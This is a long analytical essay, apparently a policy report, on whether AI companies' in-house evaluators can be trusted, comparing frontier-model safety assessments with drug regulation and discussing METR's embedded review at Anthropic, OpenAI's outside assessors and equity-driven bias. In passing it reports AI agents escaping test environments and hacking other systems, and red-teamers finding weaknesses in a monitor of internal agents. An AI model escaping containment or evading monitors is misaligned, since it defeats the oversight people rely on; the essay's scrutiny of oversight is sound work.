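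The rule still requires judgment, because somebody must decide how much evidence is enough to rule out a danger. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 was an attempt to rule one out, but respondents each put the chance only somewhere below 50 per cent, which left open a substantial risk.

Anthropic now applies the rule unevenly. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help with known weapons. It considers its misalignment threshold reached once it is "plausible" that a model could carry out disastrous sabotage, so doubt still favours caution. But it considers the AI research threshold met only "if we determine" that a model satisfies the definition, so a model stays below that threshold when the findings are unclear. The second route to that threshold is a little stricter, since Anthropic need only find it plausible that automation caused much of a doubling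 of progress.

Novel weapons fall in between. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, fell short of that threshold. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. Under a strict form of the old rule, the uncertainty might have been enough to treat the model as over the threshold. The effect of doing so would have depended on how much the existing safeguards already covered.

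Anthropic also adopted a less burdensome precaution. In late 2025 it promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the old AI research threshold. It did this because ruling out that threshold had become so subjective. Evaluators then had less reason to argue about whether a model had crossed it, since the company would write the report anyway. This works for a report, which takes little effort. A company is less likely to accept a long delay because of a doubt, and its staff would have more reason to conclude that the model was below the threshold.

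### A product that keeps changing

A drug trial tests a fixed compound at stated doses for a stated use. If the maker changes the formula or wants to sell the drug for another disease, it usually needs new evidence. An AI model has no single stated use, so evaluators have to think of the ways people might misuse it, and they can miss one without breaking any rule.

There is also no single version of a model to test. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 from different points in training, including some without safety training. Some did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work, and Anthropic used the highest scores from any of them. This was cautious, and it also removed an opportunity for bias, because nobody could lower the finding by picking a weaker snapshot.

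Companies release new models so often that they assess some of them by comparison with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, both rely partly on the conclusion that the new model was no more capable overall than one the company had already assessed. This is a reasonable shortcut if the earlier assessment was right, but if it was too lenient, the later assessments that rely on it will repeat the error.

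Medical statisticians call a related problem biocreep. If regulators approve each new drug for being nearly as good as the last, several small losses can add up to a drug that barely works. Similarly, if evaluators accepted five models in a row as only slightly more dangerous than the one before, and each increase was 10 per cent, the fifth would be about 60 per cent more dangerous than the starting point (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Anthropic guards against this in its AI research threshold by comparing progress with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly.

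Testing before release can also come too late. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, METR's founder Beth Barnes argued that companies should assess the danger before they train a model, because staff can misuse it and outsiders can steal it as soon as it exists. By then the company has also spent a lot of money on the model, which makes it hard not to use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had an internal model that appeared stronger than any it had released. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's staff were already using the model heavily, whereas most drug makers' employees do not take a drug while it is on trial.

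Findings about models also go out of date faster than findings about approved drugs, because developers routinely make models more capable by writing better software around them, as the two scores on the code task show. Anthropic's survey question about Opus 4.6 covered only the next three months. That period had passed by mid-May 2026, and people were still using the model with newer tools.

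## Does anyone outside the company check the evaluators' conclusions?

A drug company's staff may interpret a trial's results too favorably, but FDA reviewers can check for bias by examining the underlying data, repeating the analysis, and inspecting the trial sites. The agency can then refuse to approve the drug. Outsiders now hold some of these powers over AI companies. But the researchers who have seen the most data can't stop a release, and there is little sign that the officials who can stop one have seen the same data.

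### Governments that can stop a release

On paper, the European Commission comes closest to a drug regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). If Anthropic's revenue every quarter matched the $16.8 billion of its third quarter, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

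Under Articles 92 and 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask for access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk (roughly, one that could do serious harm across the EU), the Commission may demand safeguards. It may also tell the maker to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where "necessary and appropriate".

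A company doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, though. A drugmaker must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, but an AI model can stay on sale until officials find a reason to act. When the evidence is unclear, the AI company can therefore usually keep selling its model, as a drugmaker can when a drug already on sale might have a rare side effect.

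The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could examine a model on the market but might have no authority over how the company tested it beforehand.

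American states have mostly required companies to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could catch a biased finding, but none of the three laws requires a company to get approval before releasing a model.

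The federal government has blocked models without any such law. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although Trump's June order asks only for voluntary access before release.

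Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, so officials didn't have to show that either Anthropic model had reached a capability threshold. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). When the FDA turns down a drug, it tells the company why, and anyone can read the legal standard it applied. Without a published standard for AI, the public can't tell whether officials would notice a lenient finding or care about it.

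### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued that the leading AI companies should host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that he named METR as a suitable choice. By then, METR had been inside Anthropic for a month, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

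According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time researchers inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The researchers interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it. The data covered some unreleased models, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

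METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. METR estimated that this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's estimate depended a good deal on its method. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to tasks with clear answers, and the models were getting close to the top scores on many of the benchmarks.

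METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

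### Just below two, or roughly two

The size of the speed-up matters because one of Anthropic's capability thresholds is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation has plausibly caused. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report in August that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic's staff thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

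METR's staff agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

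Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Writing for herself in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she was less cautious, concluding from METR's estimates that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's policy bars its outside reviewers from holding equity in the company, while the employees whose work they review often own a lot of it. The August report is therefore a rare case in which people with and without a stake considered much the same evidence. The employees' public conclusion fell just below the threshold, while METR thought the models might be above it. Equity could have caused this difference, but there are other explanations. Anthropic's staff had reasons to think their estimate of 1.97 was too high, and it was too uncertain to tell whether the true value was above or below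 two.

It is also unclear whether a shareholder would have wanted the lower figure, since faster research is usually good news for investors. Cotra notes that by early November, Anthropic was telling investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A wish to avoid attention from regulators or rivals would explain the August wording at least as well as equity.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

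Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of how much training methods had improved and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

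A committee of the British House of Commons later asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter dated 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the unredacted report. White acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

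The FDA also keeps companies' trade secrets, but it can refuse a drug based on evidence that nobody else sees. METR can only publish its findings and hope they persuade people, so redactions weaken it much more than confidentiality weakens the FDA.

Anthropic also narrowed the assessment while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed the change, so readers know that the question is open. A drug company that stopped part of an FDA inspection would put its approval at risk.

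### OpenAI's four assessors

Outsiders had inspected one part of OpenAI before it took in embedded evaluators. METR's *Updates* describes how one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

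On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions and the assessors' own announcements.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees tell it |
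| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as it trains | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released |

These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators in September. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but also concluded that the terms fell short of the pledge.

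In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. An employee who thinks a colleague has softened a finding is unlikely to speak up under that rule.

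OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet. The company said it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. For six weeks from early December, they may read the models' raw reasoning, transcripts from earlier training and tests, and the company's written arguments that its models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to share it. Transluce takes no payment, and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The list should help readers judge how far to trust the result, since a refusal to share ordinary test records would be informative.

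The rule against publishing on unreleased models is harder to defend. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Apollo Research argued in September that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026). Transluce will study at least one unreleased model, but the public won't see the results.

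The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take complaints to it directly. The committee can delay a release, so Transluce's evidence will reach people who can act on it, although they are not outsiders.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people spent four months inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes the project's publication terms, which allow OpenAI to remove confidential evidence but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. This rule will be hard to enforce when the evidence for an unfavourable finding is confidential, as it often will be.

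Mowshowitz says Goodfire's project looks like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Turning down so much money is evidence of independence. But Goodfire's shareholders could still gain a great deal if OpenAI made another offer, so a rule that assessors may own no OpenAI stock would miss a similar financial interest.

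### How independent is METR?

METR appears in most of these arrangements, and some people in the AI safety community doubt that it is independent, partly because of its history. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for which the funder Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants in 2022. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic. METR became a separate organisation in December 2023, so this link is old and indirect. The broader worry is that evaluators and lab staff belong to one small professional world, where people are slow to accuse friends or possible future colleagues.

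According to Bot Mutiny, one member of the METR team working at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The offer presumably included stock, since so much of Anthropic's pay does. Barring evaluators from owning equity does not stop them from hoping to earn some later. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include cool-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between the assessor and the company.

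METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are the best reply to the worry about friendship. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the findings on automated research in its February report. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. In November, as Chan and Huamani report, METR wrote that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration. Evaluators protecting their friends would probably not have written either criticism, although outsiders cannot know what they left out.

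Critics also ask what happens if METR annoys a company, since the company can withdraw its access. METR itself acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator without shares can therefore still have something to lose from an unwelcome finding. A clinical investigator who criticises a drug may likewise lose the sponsor's future business, but the FDA doesn't need the sponsor's goodwill to keep reviewing its drugs.

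Shutting METR out would hurt Anthropic, particularly after its chief executive had recommended METR by name. That gives METR some protection against being shut out openly, but less against small restrictions that each have a plausible reason. METR's best defence against those is to report them, as it did with the abandoned check on computing power.

The third complaint is that outside evaluators have too little capacity. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is a small team to check a company with about 5,300 employees. METR's 2026 updates include summaries of pre-release evaluations of two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in a year when Anthropic alone released at least six. METR may have tested others without publishing a summary. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which should let it do more. People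 at METR have argued that companies' reluctance to share information limits them more than a shortage of staff does.

Companies have some reason to be careful about sharing secrets with outside evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that held the unredacted secrets of several rival labs would be an attractive target.

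A more basic weakness is that METR relies mostly on what the company gives it. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic did this. FDA inspectors can check a company's submitted results against the original patient records at the hospital, so they don't have to assume that the submission is honest.

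### Auditors whom the companies choose

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. OpenAI has described its four embedded assessors as part of how it keeps the Accord. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

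Several lawmakers want to make such auditing compulsory. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals under which the state would license private organisations to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire one of these organisations, which would report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot that lets up to five organisations issue certificates that help companies in court.

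Supporters argue that private specialists understand the models better than an agency could, and that fixed rules go out of date too quickly. Competition would push these specialists to improve their methods, and the government could take away the licences of any who did poor work.

The essay objects that companies would usually choose and pay their own auditors, who would then have a reason to compete on leniency. This concern is consistent with the experiment in which auditors approved ambiguous accounts more often when they imagined that the company had hired them. The threat of losing a licence would restrain auditors only if the government could recognise a lenient audit, which would require some of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

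Whether a company chooses its auditor probably matters more than whether it pays the auditor. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, but they can't take an application to a friendlier agency. METR, by contrast, accepts no payment from the companies it assesses but works only where they invite it.

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a danger would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a financial reason to be accurate. This should work well for harms that insurers can afford to cover, but less well for a catastrophe, because an insurer, like a shareholder, can't lose more than it has.

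### Can a company still approve its own model?

No law in the EU or the United States requires an AI company to get outside approval before an ordinary release. The company's executives still decide, largely based on their own staff's findings, and both groups usually own company stock. Since the events of June, however, companies can no longer count on being able to release the most capable American models if federal officials object. This is a kind of approval, but nobody has published the standard for it.

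Outsiders are now much more likely to correct a finding, but the correction often comes after the decision that depended on the finding. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models in November, about 16 weeks after the date its review covered. By then, Anthropic had already released newer models.

The new checks also cover some dangers better than others. METR's embedded work at Anthropic was about the automation of research, and OpenAI's four assessors are focusing on misaligned behaviour and the safeguards against it. None of them has the stated task of checking whether a model gives serious help with biological weapons, where a shareholder has one of the clearest reasons to prefer a finding below the threshold. Government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, examine some models with the developers' agreement. An Anthropic employee who skews an estimate of research speed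 must now expect METR to redo the calculation, but it is less certain that anyone outside would recheck a skewed finding about biological weapons.

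## Is equity the main thing that could bias lab evaluators?

What might sway insiders matters more when few outsiders recheck their findings. Stock is the easiest influence to measure, but evaluators also have friends at work and careers to protect, and many fear the technology they are testing. In November 2025, after the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic, several people argued publicly about which of these influences matters most.

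### An employee who took the stock

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explained that he was leaving a large charitable funder to help write Anthropic's guidance on Claude's character and values. Adam Scholl asked him in the comments why he felt comfortable accepting equity. Scholl had argued in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024) that roughly everyone whose job was to sound the alarm at an AI company risked losing huge sums by doing so.

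Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and described two ways it could do harm. Equity could distort what an employee believes, for example when she interprets a safety evaluation. It could also give her interests that differ from everyone else's, so that she acts badly even if she sees the facts clearly.

He accepted the equity anyway, because he did not want to turn down that much money lightly. He could give some of it away, and he wanted security, the freedom to choose later jobs and fund his own projects, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the stock fall, and said he might give up the equity if his role or influence changed. He also recognised that he had a conflict of interest even before any of the stock vested (became his to keep), because he would receive it only if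 he stayed.

Drake Thomas, who works on the early stage of training at Anthropic, thought the worry about equity was mostly misplaced. He believed an employee's social and professional surroundings distort judgment far more, and that even the decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco matters perhaps ten times as much as stock. He listed influences on himself, including his friends, a stable high-status job, the pleasure of having inside knowledge and a reluctance to hurt people's feelings. He said he didn't notice his equity affecting him at all when he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and that he would put more effort into reducing his taxes if money influenced him much.

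Neither man's job is to test models for dangerous capabilities, so their accounts apply to lab evaluators only indirectly. But Thomas's argument is about people in general, and medical research is relevant to part of it.

### Would anyone notice?

Another commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Thomas accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt him but remained confident that equity played a tiny part.

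Doctors have been confident about this too. *The Effects of Pharmaceutical Firm Enticements on Physician Prescribing Patterns* (Orlowski and Wateska, 1992) studied hospital doctors whom drug companies had invited on free trips to resorts to attend talks about a drug. Most of the doctors believed the trip would not change what they prescribed. Afterwards, the hospital's average use of one drug rose from 81 units to 272, and of another from 34 to 87, unlike national use of the same drugs. Some doctors may have learned good reasons to prescribe the drugs, but they were still wrong about whether the trip would affect them.

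People are quicker to see bias in others than in themselves. *Of Principles and Pens* (Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee, 2001), a survey of trainee doctors, found that 61 per cent said drug companies' promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 per cent thought the same of other doctors.

Thomas's failure to notice any influence is therefore weak evidence. His point about taxes is slightly stronger because it concerns what he does. But reducing a tax bill takes deliberate effort, while the bias that worries people in medicine can occur without any. Someone who never thinks about money might still find a reassuring test result slightly more convincing than an alarming one.

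The same doubt applies to his claim about friends and colleagues, since he also judged the size of that influence by introspection. He may well be right, but no study seems to have compared the effects of social pressure and equity on AI staff.

### Colleagues who own the same stock

Social pressure is also hard to separate from money, because a finding that delays a model makes nearly all of an evaluator's colleagues poorer. Suppose, using invented proportions, that social pressure contributes three times as much to her bias as her own stock does, and that half of that pressure exists only because her colleagues own stock. Her own stock then accounts for a quarter of her bias, while everyone's stock together accounts for five-eighths (1 + 1.5 out of 4). Even if Thomas is right that an employee's own shares matter little, equity could still be the main source of bias. Paying one evaluator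 in cash might therefore reduce bias much less than paying a whole department that way.

Sometimes a personal tie also creates a financial interest. Scholl had earlier asked Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, whether he was worried that he stood to lose an enormous sum if AI development paused. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell all her equity, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights. The FDA's rule for outside investigators would treat her shares as his.

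Career risk and equity are also linked, because an employee who loses her job loses any stock that hasn't vested. Unvested stock therefore gives her another reason not to annoy her manager. A hospital doctor who annoys a sponsor may lose future trials, but she usually keeps her job and any shares she owns.

Social pressure doesn't always favour the company. Another commenter pointed out that people who are pessimistic about AI have like-minded friends too. An evaluator who took the job because she fears the technology might lean towards finding danger, and her friends outside the company might admire her for it. If evaluators lean in different directions, their errors may partly cancel out in a large group, but a team of three to ten people testing one ability is too small for this to be reliable.

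One participant agreed that having friends who all believe in the company might be worse than owning its stock, and concluded that employees should refuse the stock and plan for the influence of their friends. This seems right. Equity could be worth removing even if it is the smaller problem, because a company can change how it pays evaluators but can't choose their friends.

### Giving the money away

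Some employees have promised much of their stock to charity. Thomas made a legally binding pledge to donate half of his and expected to donate most of the rest. According to him, Anthropic adds $3 for every $1 that relatively early employees donate, up to half of their equity, and $1 for every $1 that later employees donate, up to a quarter. All of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, though these pledges are apparently not legally binding.

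An evaluator who pledges stock to charity personally gains less from a high share price, but her charities gain from it instead. The table uses the earlier example of an evaluator with $10 million of stock and an unwelcome finding that lowers the expected share price by 1 per cent, assuming that Anthropic pays its match in shares and that the charities haven't sold any.

| Pledge | Her own loss | Her charities' loss |
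|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $0 |
| Half, matched 3 to 1 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| A quarter, matched 1 to 1 | $75,000 | $50,000 |

The pledge has halved the early employee's personal loss, but she and her charities together now lose $250,000 from the finding. If she values a dollar for those charities at more than 25 cents of her own money, the pledge has increased her incentive to protect the share price. For the later employee, the threshold is 50 cents. People who pledge half their wealth probably value a dollar for their charities at more than 50 cents of their own money.

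People may also find it easier to excuse their own bias when it would help others. In *Self-Serving Altruism?*, Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2013) found that people cheated more in experiments when other people would benefit too. An evaluator who believes her shares will pay for malaria treatment could feel justified in giving a model the benefit of the doubt.

Thomas accepts that pledged money is still a source of bias. He argues that his own equity adds little to it, because many colleagues with far more stock want to fund similar causes. He would want Anthropic to succeed for their sake even if he owned nothing. If so, paying him in cash would not remove the incentive. A charity can remove its own incentive by selling the stock, since a later fall in the price would then cost it nothing.

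The founders' pledge still leaves them with large sums. If Dario Amodei gives away 80 per cent of a stake worth $19.9 billion, he keeps about $4 billion, and a 1 per cent fall in its value would cost him about $40 million.

### Evaluators would share in a catastrophe

Many people at AI companies believe their product could kill them, whereas an investigator who hides a drug's side effects doesn't usually take the drug. Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate above 10 per cent within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). On the face of it, someone who believes this has a much better reason to be careful than a cardiologist with shares in a drug company.

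That reason outweighs the money only if a single finding changes the danger enough. Suppose understating a hazard saves the evaluator an expected $100,000. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If she values her own life at that amount, understating the hazard leaves her worse off only if it raises her chance of dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points ($100,000 ÷ $13 million). If she values her life at $50 million, the threshold is 0.2 points. Few findings about one model could plausibly change anyone's risk that much, even if the total risk from AI is 10 per cent. Hubinger himself judged current models to be low-risk.

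The result changes if she also counts everyone else. An extra one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, which no decent person would trade for $100,000. So she is restrained mainly by concern for other people, which good doctors also have for their patients. Fear for her own life adds little.

Competition weakens even that concern. If she thinks another company will release an equally dangerous model next month, she may conclude that an honest finding would cost her money and save nobody. Carlsmith suggests that even entirely selfish people would probably do better if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, came at least a few years later. But that benefit depends on the whole industry waiting, which one evaluator can't bring about. She would still lose the money if only her own company waited.

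One commenter thought that something had already gone wrong if an employee cared more about money than about human survival. Another replied that survival will rarely be obviously at stake in a particular case, and that honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is unclear. In practice, an evaluator probably has to decide whether a few ambiguous test results are good enough, when her shares may gain within months and the harm may never come. No experiment seems to have tested how people weigh a private gain against a shared risk of this kind, so claims about how evaluators' own exposure to the risk affects their judgment rest mostly on argument.

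### What lab employees did in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that 1,293 people signed within two days, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

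Many of the signatories presumably owned stock that a slowdown could have made less valuable. But they didn't ask any company to stop, and a slowdown that everyone had to follow would not send customers to a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, so signing did not mean defying an employer. An evaluator who reports that her own company's model is too dangerous to release is much more isolated than the signatories were.

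Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked there for four months and still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He also said that he had not seen the company compromise safety, though he feared that competition would lead it to cut corners. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who stayed, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

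Mills notes that researchers who earlier left other companies over safety, particularly Google, presumably did so after their stock had vested. This suggests that equity can also make people more independent. Unvested stock gives an employee a reason to stay and keep quiet, but once she has sold her stock she can afford to lose her job, which is one of the freedoms Carlsmith wanted the money for. However, if people leave once they are rich enough to speak freely, newer staff whose stock hasn't vested will do the evaluations.

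David Robinson's work was closer to an evaluator's. He wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and resigned after three and a half years. In an October essay for *The Atlantic*, he blamed the company's culture and its rush from one launch to the next. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. Robinson's complaint gives Thomas some support, because a company could have a bad culture and rush its launches without paying anyone in stock.

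The clearest example of career pressure is disputed. At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It first said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' later accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" that an investigation had confirmed, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

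Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more detail. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. The three wrote in their joint letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

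OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who leak secrets, including safety staff. But the researchers also warned that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals was discouraging colleagues from disagreeing openly, which could happen whichever account is right. An evaluator who isn't sure what she may tell METR has a reason to tell it less, whether or not she owns stock.

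### Why these cases can't measure the effect

Equity clearly doesn't silence everyone, but we can't infer much from these cases about how much it affects the average evaluator, because we hear about the people who resign or protest and not about those who quietly soften a finding. Suppose 1,000 evaluators each find an unwelcome result, and 900 would report it if they owned no stock. If owning stock reduces that number to 600, outsiders will still see hundreds of honest reports and won't be able to tell that 300 are missing. Most of the 300 evaluators who didn't report may not realise that the stock influenced them.

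A company could measure the bias by giving two groups of its evaluators the same test records, telling one group that the records came from the company's own model and the other that they came from a rival's. If the first group judged the model less dangerous, the difference would show the combined effect of stock, loyalty and career interests.

The effect of owning stock would be harder to separate from other influences, because the employees with the most shares have often been at the company longest and have the most friends there. But if the company sets stock grants in dollars, people who joined just before a jump in its valuation received many more shares than people who joined just after, for much the same job. Comparing those two groups would come closer to isolating the effect of equity than studying any resignation could.

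## Which of medicine's safeguards would work inside an AI company?

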